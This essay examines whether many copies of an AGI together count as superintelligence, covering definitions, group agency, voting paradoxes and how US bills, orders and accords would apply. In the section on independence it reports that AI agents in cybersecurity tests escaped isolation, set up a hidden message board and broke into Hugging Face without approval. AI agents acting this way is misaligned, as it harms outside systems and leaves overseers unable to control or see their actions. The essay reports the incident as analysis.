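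Legg and Hutter's measure can score a group of AGIs that acts through one interface, so AIXI's score is an upper limit for such a group, whatever its size. This suggests that there is a lot of room above human intelligence, but it doesn't show where superintelligence begins or how far extra copies could raise a group's score. The original theory is also awkward for groups because AIXI, which is not itself computable, considers only computable worlds and so cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory deals with this.

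### Independence instead of ability

Some definitions of ASI depend more on who sets an AI's goals than on what the AI can do. Glenn (2023) defines ASI as AGI so advanced that it "sets its own goals and strategies independent of human awareness or understanding" in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper from The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. In Glenn's account, humans set an AGI's goals. Ability alone does not separate the two, because Glenn's AGI can already rewrite its own code and keep getting smarter, faster than humans do.

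A group of AGIs does not meet this definition just by adding members. If a company's hundred thousand AGIs cured every known disease because the company told them to, they would not be an ASI in Glenn's sense. AIs can also act without human awareness even if they are not especially intelligent. Imas and colleagues recount that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another discovered a shared store of software. They improvised a message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents devised this strategy themselves, without approval from the people running the tests. It is less clear whether their goals were their own, because they organised around mistaken beliefs about how the tests would be graded and so may have been pursuing a distorted version of the assigned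 task. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages, which suggests that a large group may be able to act unnoticed more easily than a single AI.

Glenn's definition suits people whose main worry is losing control, because an obedient AI, however capable, poses a different danger from one with its own plans. But the definition would be hard to apply, because an AI's secret goals would no longer be secret once someone discovered them.

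*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) combines both ideas and defines ASI as a system that surpasses humans in virtually all domains and "can potentially set its own goals". The word "potentially" makes the second condition weak. Very few systems that met the first condition would fail the second, so in practice the paper defines ASI by ability.

### A group of 100,000 AGIs

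In the earlier example, a company has a hundred thousand copies of one AGI. If each copy thinks at about human speed, whether the group is superintelligent depends on the bar for AGI and the bar for superintelligence. In the table, "by definition" means the answer follows from the two definitions, without any evidence about how well groups work.

| Each AGI matches | Superintelligence must beat the best individual | Superintelligence must beat a large organisation | Superintelligence must beat all humanity together |
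|---|---|---|---|
| A median person at most tasks | Plausibly | Not on present evidence | Not on present evidence |
| A top expert at essentially all tasks | By definition | Plausibly | Not on present evidence |

A group of expert-level AGIs can beat the best individual human even if only one copy answers, since no person is a top expert at everything. This is strictly true only when the comparison is with one person's abilities taken as a whole, because an AGI that only ties with the world's best chess player has not outperformed 100% of humans at chess. But an AI is unlikely to tie exactly with the champion in every field, and a hundred thousand copies could make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one.

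To be superintelligent, a group of median-level AGIs has to outperform the best human, not just its own best member. *Superminds Test* (2026) uses the lower standard, defining collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member could alone, and notes that neither adding members nor improving them guarantees it. Agents that never read each other's work are equivalent to the same number of separate agents. The verdict on whether the group would be superintelligent is "plausibly", mainly because Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. On those tasks, the group would beat the best human from the start. But if the AGI is only average at planning, teamwork would have to make the group better than the best human planner, and the same applies to every other field in which the AGI is average.

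#### Median-level AGIs against an organisation

Large organisations have an advantage that copies lack, because their members are good at different things. Imas and colleagues show this with a small example. Each worker has a score for coding and a score for writing. A coder scores 9 and 1, and a writer scores 1 and 9. They calculate a team's competence from its members' average scores, with a formula that penalises weakness in either skill:

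competence = 2 / (1/average coding + 1/average writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 3 at both skills has a competence of 3, which is higher than any one person's in the example. But a hundred thousand copies of it still average 3 at both skills, so their competence is also 3, which is lower than the human team's.

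Being superhuman at one skill doesn't help the AI much. An AI that scored 12 for coding, well above the best human coder, and 3 for writing would have a competence of 4.8. Copies of it would still be slightly less competent than the team of coders and writers.

The example is theoretical, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. In their model, competence determines output per member for a group of a given size, so enough copies could still produce more in total. That would help with routine work, but a thousand mediocre drug designs may not add up to one good one. The company could also turn its copies into specialists. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI could replay many lifetimes of experience to train a specialist instance, which its owner could then copy. If that worked, the group would have some of the variety of a human organisation, but an AI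 could qualify as a median-level AGI without being able to do this.

#### Expert-level AGIs against an organisation

If each AGI is a top expert at everything, the group already has varied expertise, so the comparison depends on how much work it can do. Genewein and colleagues say "tens of thousands" of experts. If that means 50,000, they do 500,000 expert-years of work over ten years, and the ASI should beat them in about one year. A person works perhaps 2,000 hours a year and an AI that never stops works 8,760, so 100,000 AGIs would do about 440,000 expert-years of work in that year.

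The AGIs would roughly tie with the experts on labour, but an ASI has to outperform them. The AGIs would also have newer tools than those of 2010, and each would understand every specialty, so they would lose less when passing work to one another. Running them at twice human speed would double the amount of work. But they might organise themselves badly. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies, governments and academic fields seem slow compared with the people in them, and a group of AGIs could be too. Imas and colleagues consider current AI models still fairly poor at coordinating. "Plausibly" seems right, but only if the group is well organised.

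Aguirre's definitions shorten the step from AGI to superintelligence. He compares full AGI to many top experts combined, so a single AGI already has the ability of a group of people. To count as superintelligent, it has to outperform collective human expertise, and Aguirre allows the advantage to be in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures", so speed alone might be enough. One AGI lacks the capacity to do all those experts' work at once, but copying it supplies that capacity.

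Aguirre seems to hold a similar view. He suggests, as a "bare baseline" for superintelligence, a large number of AGIs that each far exceed the best human expert, think a hundred times as fast as people, remember a great deal and coordinate extremely well. This baseline requires more than copying an AGI, since his definition of AGI requires only that it match the top expert. But the differences are all a matter of degree and don't require a new kind of mind. A standard based on his remark about feats that no collection of humans can perform would be harder to meet, because a group that did the experts' work ten times faster might not do anything that the experts couldn't do eventually.

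#### All of humanity

Outperforming all of humanity on a single problem is less difficult than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues use "human collective" to mean the best that a group recruited from the entire population could achieve, whether through its best individual or a group of the ideal size. On most problems, eight billion people would do no better than the right fifty thousand, because the rest would get in the way. A group of AGIs that beat the best possible human organisation at a problem would therefore have beaten humanity at it too.

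But humanity works on all its problems at once, across every research field, company and government. A hundred thousand AGIs at human speed could do the work of only about 440,000 people. At Aguirre's figure of 100 times human speed, they could do the work of 44 million, about half a percent of the people alive, although every AGI would be a top expert. This is why the verdict is "not on present evidence", even for expert-level AGIs.

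This conclusion depends heavily on the number of copies, which could change quickly. If the number grows tenfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a hundred thousand instances would become ten billion in five years, more than the number of people. The main uncertainty would then be whether so many AGIs could work together.

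## When does a group of AGIs count as one intelligence?

Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence refer to "a system" or "an intellect" without specifying how to tell one from many. This matters little for one program on one computer. But with a hundred thousand AGIs, whether "the system" outperforms a drug company may depend on whether the term means a single copy or all of them together. Laws that regulate AI "systems" have the same problem.

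### What makes many instances one system?

Instances might form one system because they have the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves), share a memory, pursue the same goal, belong to the same operator, or produce something together. The table applies these five tests to four cases. One is copies of a model answering questions from unrelated users, as chatbots do today. Another is copies working as a directed team, like the hundred thousand designing a drug. The third is a market in which agents belonging to different firms trade with one another. The last is an automated company in which AIs, possibly bought from several developers, do every job, including management.

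| Case | Same weights | Shared memory | Shared goal | One operator | Joint output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies serving unrelated users | Yes | Usually not | No | Yes | No |
| Directed team of copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market of different firms' agents | No | No | No | No | In part |
| Automated company | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Having the same weights doesn't seem to be what makes a group of AGIs one intelligence. Identical twins have the same genes and are still two people. Copies of a model helping a hundred thousand strangers with their homework don't seem to be one system, but an automated company does, even if its AI engineers come from one developer and its AI accountants from another. AGIs with the same weights do have the same strengths and blind spots.

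Groups can share a memory to different degrees. Everyone who reads the same encyclopedia shares one in a weak sense. Identical AIs could share much more because, as Genewein and colleagues note, they can pool the raw signals they learn from, for example by averaging updates to their weights. What one copy learned from its user would then change all of them. A chatbot built this way would hold a hundred thousand separate conversations but learn as one system. Chatbots do not usually work this way now, because developers mostly freeze a model's weights before releasing it.

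A common goal isn't enough to make a group one intelligence, since two rival laboratories can both be trying to cure the same disease. A common operator isn't enough either, since a bank's fraud detector and its customer chatbot don't make up one intelligence. But an operator can change the other answers in the table. A company whose copies are talking to strangers today could have them all designing a drug tomorrow by giving them new instructions. Someone worried about what a company could do with its AIs should therefore count every copy it can redirect.

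Joint output seems to be the best test of whether to count a group as one intelligence when comparing performance. Copies that answer unrelated users have no single product to compare with a drug company's unless someone combines their answers. A market is harder to classify. Its agents jointly determine prices without any of them intending to, and Genewein and colleagues think that a market of AGIs might allocate resources and make discoveries at unprecedented speed. But nobody can give a market a task as an owner can give one to a company. A customer can hire one agent that buys the skills it lacks from others, and these agents together form a system for as long as the job lasts.

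A group can be very productive and still not meet some definitions. Bostrom's 1998 definition required an intellect, and Glenn's requires a system that sets its own goals.

### Groups as agents

Philosophers were asking whether a group can have beliefs and goals of its own long before anyone could run a hundred thousand copies of a program. The best-known account is by Christian List and Philip Pettit. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List defines an agent as something that has belief-like states representing how things are, has desire-like states representing how it would like things to be, and can act on its surroundings to get what it wants in light of what it believes. A carmaker that expects demand for electric cars to rise, wants more profit and builds a battery factory seems to meet all three conditions.

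"Microsoft intends to increase its profits" may just be short for a claim about its managers, but List gives a reason to take it literally. He replies that economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents, and that scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we can't explain something's behaviour without assuming that it has a certain property, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for much the same reason.

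The argument does not cover every group. Treating the pedestrians on a street as an agent would explain nothing about them. Workers on strike act together, but List thinks the agents are still the individual workers. But a group can be an agent even if its members disagree about what its goals should be.

Explaining a group's behavior only in terms of what the group "believes" can also hide why it believes it. Committee members, for example, sometimes misstate their views on one question to get their way on another. This problem might be smaller among copies of an AGI that all want the same thing.

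Under List's conditions, copies serving unrelated users don't form an agent, just as the pedestrians don't. A market isn't an agent either, although the firms trading in it may be. The automated company is the clearest example of a group agent, since it would keep pursuing profit whichever AIs it employed. The directed team is less clear. If a person sets its goal and one copy makes all the decisions, it may be simpler to call that copy the agent and the others its tools.

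### The discursive dilemma

An agent needs consistent beliefs to act sensibly. Voting is the obvious way for a group to form beliefs, but it can produce contradictions even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three AGIs run a drug company. They vote on P, that a new drug works, on Q, that the company can make it cheaply, and on "P and Q". The company will launch the drug if both are true.

| Member | P: it works | Q: it is cheap to make | P and Q |
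|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three contradicts itself. B rejects "P and Q" because it rejects Q, and C because it rejects P. But P and Q each have a majority, and only A accepts both. The company as a whole therefore believes that the drug works and that it is cheap to make, but denies that both are true.

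The majority views in a group can even imply a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They should do so if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different claim and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each claim has a two-thirds majority, and together the claims imply that the employees should make the sacrifice.

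Adding members doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each member is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on P and Q, independently of the others. Three members then face the dilemma in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9% of the time. A very large group faces it about 25% of the time, because that is how often majorities support both P and Q. Only about a quarter of the members accept both, so a vote on "P and Q" almost always fails. Copies of one model would not be independent. If they always agreed, they would never face the dilemma, but their vote would always match the answer of a single copy.

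A group can't avoid the problem by keeping its members' reasons private. Pettit observes that even if members vote on separate questions over months without sharing their reasons, they will eventually reach a question that their earlier decisions have already settled. They must then follow those decisions or contradict them.

A cleverer voting rule would not fully solve the problem. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, sets out a theorem that he and Pettit proved in 2002. If a group must judge P, Q and "P and Q", no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

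- It works for every possible combination of consistent and complete views among the members.
- It always gives the group consistent and complete views.
- It decides each proposition only from the members' views on that proposition, and by the same standard for all of them.
- It gives every member equal weight.

The theorem also holds with "P or Q" or "if P then Q" in place of "P and Q". To be consistent, a group therefore has to give up one of the other conditions or stop requiring a view on everything.

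The three AGIs could vote only on P and Q and deduce the rest. The company would then launch a drug that two of its three directors think it shouldn't. By the same method, Pettit's employees would lose a pay rise that they all wanted to keep. In more complicated cases, a group may go through the propositions one by one and let earlier judgments overrule later votes, but then whoever sets the order can influence the outcome.

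Alternatively, the group could accept only what a large majority accepts. To guarantee consistency, the required share must be above (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest set of propositions that can't all be true but could be if any one were dropped. Here the set is P, Q and "not both", so k is 3 and the share must be above two thirds. With three members that means unanimity, and the company would reach no view on anything, which is the kind of stalemate this method usually produces.

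The group could also compromise by choosing the consistent set of views that has the fewest disagreements with its members' views. In this example that produces a three-way tie between A's, B's and C's views, because adopting any one member's views involves four disagreements in total.

The group could also do what one member says. A human group that does this loses most of what its other members know. A group of AGIs might lose less, because an AGI chief executive could, as Genewein and colleagues put it, more or less literally talk to every employee. It could also read everything the other copies had written before it decided. But a single AGI would still make the final judgment, with more information than the others and the same ability to use it.

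Pettit thinks that groups which prioritize keeping their collective views consistent have minds of their own, since those views can differ from the views of most or even all of their members. This is a good reason to treat such a group as more than a list of members, but not to think it is intelligent. A company that launches a drug against the judgment of most of its directors may be an agent, but it isn't obviously an intelligent one.

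### Raising the bar instead

Genewein and colleagues mostly avoid this question. Their ASI may consist of millions of instances, and they say they set the bar as high as a large organisation so that they don't have to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives. The same test then applies to one enormous mind and to a million cooperating copies. If the bar were the best individual, it would matter a great deal whether comparing a group with one person was fair.

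This seems sensible, but an evaluator still has to decide which instances are taking part, and that could be hard if one company's AIs bought half of their work from another's. It also doesn't help with AGI, because Genewein and colleagues compare an AGI with a single person. If a thousand narrow programs can collectively do everything a person can, someone has to decide whether together they count as an AGI.

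### General intelligence in a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) would count a group of agents as one intelligence if the agents were generally intelligent together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of less capable agents, which they call "patchwork AGI". Their example is a report on a company's finances. One agent manages the job. It asks a second to find market news and company filings, a third to extract figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. The first agent then writes up the results. The group can do financial analysis even though none of its members can do it alone. A single current model can do all of these steps, so the example is now more useful as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for it.

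Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument has held up better. The strongest models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents, and standard protocols let those agents find and hire one another. If this continues, AGI might be a "state of affairs" in the economy instead of a product that somebody releases. It could arrive gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks, and perhaps nobody would notice at first. To detect it, they would look for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.

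Tests of individual agents could miss the change. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on this hypothesis, argues that an operator could cross the threshold without changing any agent, by improving how agents route work and exchange messages. The agents' ability still matters in its model, because more capable agents can sustain more distinct roles, while crude ones can sustain "a coder and a reviewer, not an organization".

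In *The gathering swarm*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Gharbawi points out similar cases in nature. Ants build complex nests without a plan, and no single neuron is intelligent. But he concedes that today's networks of AI agents lack the agency and intentionality he thinks general intelligence needs. He also reports critics' worries that a distributed system might not keep a unified identity and that its parts could develop conflicting goals. A patchwork that passed every performance test could still fail List's conditions for being an agent.

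A network might also hire human experts for tasks its agents can't do. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this arguably makes it trivial to call the network an AGI, because almost any AI is general if a person fills the gaps. They would still count the network as an AGI "in a weaker sense" if people did only narrow or physical jobs while the AIs set the objectives and coordinated the work. That is a reasonable criterion, but it depends on whether people or AIs are in control, which measuring the network's abilities would not reveal.

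If general intelligence arrived this way, there might be no single AGI to copy a hundred thousand times. A company that owned a whole patchwork could copy it. But if the patchwork were spread across a market of competing firms, nobody could copy it, and it could grow only as the market grew.

### Are companies already superintelligent?

If a network of narrow programs can be a general intelligence, perhaps a network of people can be a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues write in passing that human intelligence combines into "superintelligent social and organizational entities", and cite Danzig's argument that bureaucracies and markets are forms of artificial intelligence. List similarly suggests that group agents are AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic, and that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better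 than any person does. Companies also routinely design and build modern airliners, which nobody could do alone.

Using the word this way leaves it with little meaning. If an aircraft manufacturer is superintelligent, then superintelligence has existed for about a century, a group of AGIs would qualify once it did as well as an ordinary company, and a ban on superintelligence would ban large firms. Hardly anyone who hopes for superintelligence or fears it has this in mind. Genewein and colleagues' own description of ASI also excludes human organisations, because an ASI has to outperform the best of them, so their passing remark must use the word more loosely.

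One can keep the comparison without making the word meaningless by replying that human groups are slow and limited by their members. People exchange ideas by talking and writing, so a large organisation needs layers of managers to pass information up and decisions down. It can't copy its best engineer. It can divide a problem among thousands of people, but somebody has to understand each part. Pettit's employees can reach a conclusion that none of them holds, but this happens only because of how they count votes and doesn't show deeper understanding.

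AGIs could escape some of these limits by running faster, communicating more and making many copies of their best engineer. But each would still be limited to what an AGI can understand, and these advantages are matters of degree. An automated company whose AIs were about as capable as ordinary employees, and worked no faster, would be about as superintelligent as a human company. If we don't call the human company superintelligent, we shouldn't call the automated one superintelligent until it does much better.

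## Do laws and official texts cover a group of AGIs?

American lawmakers and officials have begun to use the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" in bills, laws and executive orders. Whether these texts apply to a group of AGIs often depends on details of wording. For example, a definition may refer to one model or to AI in general, and a duty may depend on how a developer trained an AI or on what the AI can do.

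Suppose a company trains a model using 5 × 10^25 operations, where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication, and then runs 100,000 copies together on one job. Each copy does most kinds of mental work about as well as an ordinary adult, but it loses track after a few hours and can't improve its own design. The group can work on a project for months because copies hand their work to fresh ones, and it can improve itself because a few thousand copies do AI research and rewrite the group's software. Which laws and official texts would apply to this company?

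### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, that would make developers of the most advanced AI systems submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three characteristics:

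- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

This bar is low, because an AI only has to match human performance and the bill does not specify which humans. If it means the median person, the second characteristic is close to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. The bill's superintelligence would then be an AGI that can also work alone for a long time and improve itself. The company's group would not have to outdo a drug company or a research field to qualify. A single copy lacks the first and third characteristics, but the group seems to have all three.

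The definition also seems broad enough to include a group. The bill defines artificial intelligence as "technology that enables a device or software" to do things like make predictions and decisions. A hundred thousand copies, along with the software that connects them, could be technology in this sense. The definition also includes AI that people can "easily" modify, so even a single copy might qualify if anyone could turn it into such a group with software that is easy to get. Adding software that coordinates the copies arguably modifies the technology, though the company's lawyers would reply that running a model more times doesn't modify it.

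However, the company would have no duties under the bill. These apply only to developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, and the company used half of that. It would not have to join the testing programme or hand over its code and weights on request, or face the fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of superintelligence affects only the work of the Department of Energy, which would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent and would prepare options for the government, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence seemed likely.

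The whole group might count as one AI system, because the definition is "a particular model, program, or tool" and the software that coordinates the copies is a program. Its training compute would still be 5 × 10^25 operations, not 100,000 times that, because all the copies come from the same training run.

Oddly, the answer might change if the company used two different models. If each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and a court treated the group as one system, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 and the bill would apply. This distinction may be reasonable, since a varied group can be more capable than a uniform one, but probably no one drafted the bill with it in mind.

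With a larger training run, the company would fall under the bill, but the group might not. The department would test the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control "for a given advanced AI system". Its testers could run many copies together, but the bill doesn't require it. The bill also bans companies from deploying an advanced system without taking part in the programme. It defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company that kept its hundred thousand copies in-house would not have deployed them. The company would still have to take part in the testing, because that duty applies to anyone who designs or owns an advanced system for use in commerce.

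### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Sanders' office called the bill "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. The sponsors' summary gives a definition, but the bill's wording could differ.

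*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. This resembles the Hawley-Blumenthal definition without autonomy and self-improvement, and "a broad range" is a weaker requirement than "most". Each of the company's copies would meet the definition, so the company would break the law by running even one. Read literally, the definition might also cover some models already on sale. The Act would in effect ban AGI, so nobody would need to decide whether a group of AGIs is superintelligent in order to apply it.

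The alternative definition is "AI systems that have sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Bringing down the American government would be one way to do this. This definition could apply to groups of weaker or narrower AIs. Suppose each member of a group can only break into computers, write propaganda or move money, but together they could bring down the American government. No member has a broad range of human abilities, but the group has the capability that the definition describes. The definition applies regardless of how much computation was used to train them.

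The plural "systems" makes this reading natural but doesn't guarantee it. Under the Dictionary Act, a general law on how to read federal statutes, plural words include the singular and vice versa, unless the context indicates otherwise. A court could therefore take "AI systems that have" to mean "any AI system that has". By the same rule, "a particular model" in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill might cover several models. Neither reading settles whether the abilities of several systems should be added together.

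The penalties make this uncertainty more serious. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. American courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The drafters could remove most of the doubt by adding a phrase such as "alone or in combination".

### AGI in defence law

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual act that authorises military spending, set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", not AGI.

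This probably does little harm, because the committee's job is to study AI and write policy for the Defense Department. It can't fine a company or refuse it a licence. Its subjects also go well beyond AGI, and include the infrastructure needed to run AI at large scale and "the uses of artificial intelligence capabilities" by adversaries. If a rival country ran 100,000 copies of a modest model together, the committee could study that whether or not anyone called the result an AGI.

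The missing definition could still affect what the committee finds. It must assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Officials could conclude that a rival is close to AGI if they have the median person in mind, or far from it if they have top experts in mind. Leaving AGI undefined would be riskier in a later law that imposed duties on companies.

### "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI

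On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order in full. For now, the order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in an existing statute. The term therefore covers the company's group, but it also covers each copy in the group and a program that filters junk email.

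As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute and imposes no obligations on private companies. It may matter mainly because it gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a definition for Congress to consider, though it doesn't require him to publish it. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition than the current one for AI, that could change which products existing laws cover.

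The order requires the proposed definition to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section. These include amplifying human ingenuity and letting Americans achieve "what was previously impossible" in nearly every field. This describes what people can do with AI's help, not how AI compares with an expert, an organisation or humanity, and something similar was true of computers. One good model could meet a definition along these lines, so the definition would not help anyone decide whether a group of AGIs was superintelligent.

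Using the word for all AI could also cause confusion if Congress regulated superintelligence in the older sense. Both bills define "artificial superintelligence", so its legal meaning in them wouldn't change. But an agency enforcing a ban on artificial superintelligence would have to call ordinary, permitted AI "Super Intelligence" in its letters. Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory too. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and could be challenged on free-speech grounds.

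On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the term "super intelligence" here "refers broadly to AI". The accord's commitments apply to "frontier models", roughly the most advanced ones. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the commitments at length. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for oversight.

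A company whose only model was well behind the frontier could reasonably think that none of this was meant for it. If it also trained a frontier model, the case for including the group would be stronger. The companies commit to monitoring models "during training and deployment" and to ensuring that "their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second commitment depends on what the models do, so a thousand copies that broke into a system together would breach it just as one copy would.

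The accord is voluntary, so no regulator can require a company to read it this way. Arnold & Porter note that signatories that break their public commitments may still face legal risk, such as claims of unfair or deceptive practices. This risk gives a company a reason to keep its promise as it understands it, but not to adopt the broadest interpretation.

| Text | Legal force | Does it reach the group? | Words that decide it |
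|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, definition of superintelligence | None unless enacted | Probably | "technology"; "can easily be modified" |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, duties on developers | None unless enacted | No | "trained using" more than 10^26 operations |
| Sanders-Casar summary | None unless enacted | Yes, because it reaches each copy | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Defence act, section 1535 | Law, but binds only the Pentagon | Yes, as something to study | "uses of artificial intelligence capabilities" |
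| Executive order on "Super Intelligence" | Binds federal agencies | Yes, along with nearly all other AI | "technologies and systems" |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Only if the company also has frontier models, and then arguably | "their models"; "deployment" |

### Why a limit on training misses the group

A model's training compute is the same no matter how many copies a company runs, so a threshold based on it doesn't reflect the size of a group. Training compute is still useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator can check it against records of how many chips ran for how long. It is also a rough guide to how capable a single model will be. Limiting it might restrain groups indirectly by keeping each member less capable.

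Some round numbers show how much this leaves out. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of one. Suppose the company's model has 200 billion parameters and each copy processes 100 tokens a second. Then

operations per token = 2 × 200 billion = 4 × 10^11

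operations per second for one copy = 100 × 4 × 10^11 = 4 × 10^13

operations per second for 100,000 copies = 4 × 10^18

Over a year, that comes to about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times what the company used to train the model. The group would pass 10^26 in a little over nine months. But none of this is training, so the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would still count only the original 5 × 10^25 operations.

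If the copies kept learning on the job, the company would be training the model while running it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running takes about two. If the company continually updated the model's weights using everything the hundred thousand copies processed, it would perform another 5 × 10^25 training operations in about seven weeks. The bill might then apply, depending on whether a court counted all of this as training the same system. A company could avoid this by freezing the weights and having the copies keep written notes, even if the notes made the group nearly as capable as updating the weights would.

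Fixed training limits also become weaker as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. If that improvement applied fully to training, a developer who needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations to build an AGI this year could build an equally capable one next year with 5 × 10^25, which is below the bill's threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution and the resolution became law. That process would be slow if thresholds needed changing every year.

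### What a rule could count instead

A rule could count the computation a company uses to run AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes limiting the computation used to run AI systems as well as to train them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill already contains much of the language such a rule would need. It defines "computing power" to include the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI, although its threshold counts only training. Congress could extend the threshold to any system that a company used more than 10^26 operations to train, or to run in any one year. The company in the example would then have to take part in the testing programme.

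The bill would also have the Department of Energy prepare proposals within 360 days for the "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage", computing resources and cloud deployments. Such monitoring could produce the information needed to enforce a limit on running AI, but the proposals would only be recommendations to Congress, and the bill would not set such a limit.

A limit on the computation used to run AI would also cover ordinary online services. On the same assumptions, 10^26 operations a year would run about 80,000 copies constantly. A chatbot company holding that many conversations at any moment would exceed the limit, even if every user were asking for help with homework. A social network that used AI to choose which posts to show might exceed it too, though nobody would call its software a group of AGIs.

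A regulator could count only the copies that work together and leave out those that serve unrelated customers. But a company can move copies from customers to a joint project overnight, and an inspector who sees only how busy the chips are may not notice. The company could also divide a project among several subsidiaries or rent computers under several names. Counting everything a company controls would be harder to evade, but would include far more harmless activity.

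How serious this is depends on what the law does when a system crosses the line. It would be absurd to shut down a chatbot because it was popular. It is much less burdensome to require a company that runs AI on this scale to register, report what the copies are doing and let the regulator test them together. The regulator could exempt narrow systems, such as those that rank posts, and concentrate on companies that can easily turn their copies into a team. The broad count would work best as a reason for closer review, with any ban depending on what the regulator found.

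Limiting the number of instances would be simpler to explain but probably worse. One fast instance can do as much work as ten slow ones, so a company limited to 50,000 instances could get twice the work from them by doubling their speed. Instances are also hard to count, because a single computer often processes many conversations at once. A limit on operations accounts for speed and treats a hundred thousand copies of a tiny spelling program differently from a hundred thousand AGIs. It would still need regular revision as AGIs became more efficient. If the computation needed per copy fell to a third of the previous year's level every year, a limit that allowed 80,000 copies today would allow 240,000 next year and about 19 million after five years.

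### Testing what the group can do

A rule could also depend on what a company's AIs can do together, regardless of how much computation they use. This comes closest to what people are worried about. It would cover a dangerous group even if it used little computation, and exclude a harmless group even if it was enormous. The alternative definition in the Sanders-Casar summary takes this approach. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle", so monitoring would continue after training.

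Somebody has to measure the group's joint capability, preferably before the group does any harm, and this is difficult. Running the company's hundred thousand copies on one test for 30 days would take about 10^25 operations, a fifth of what it took to train the model. The result would also depend on how well the testers organised the copies, so a group that failed with one set of coordinating software might succeed with better software written six months later.

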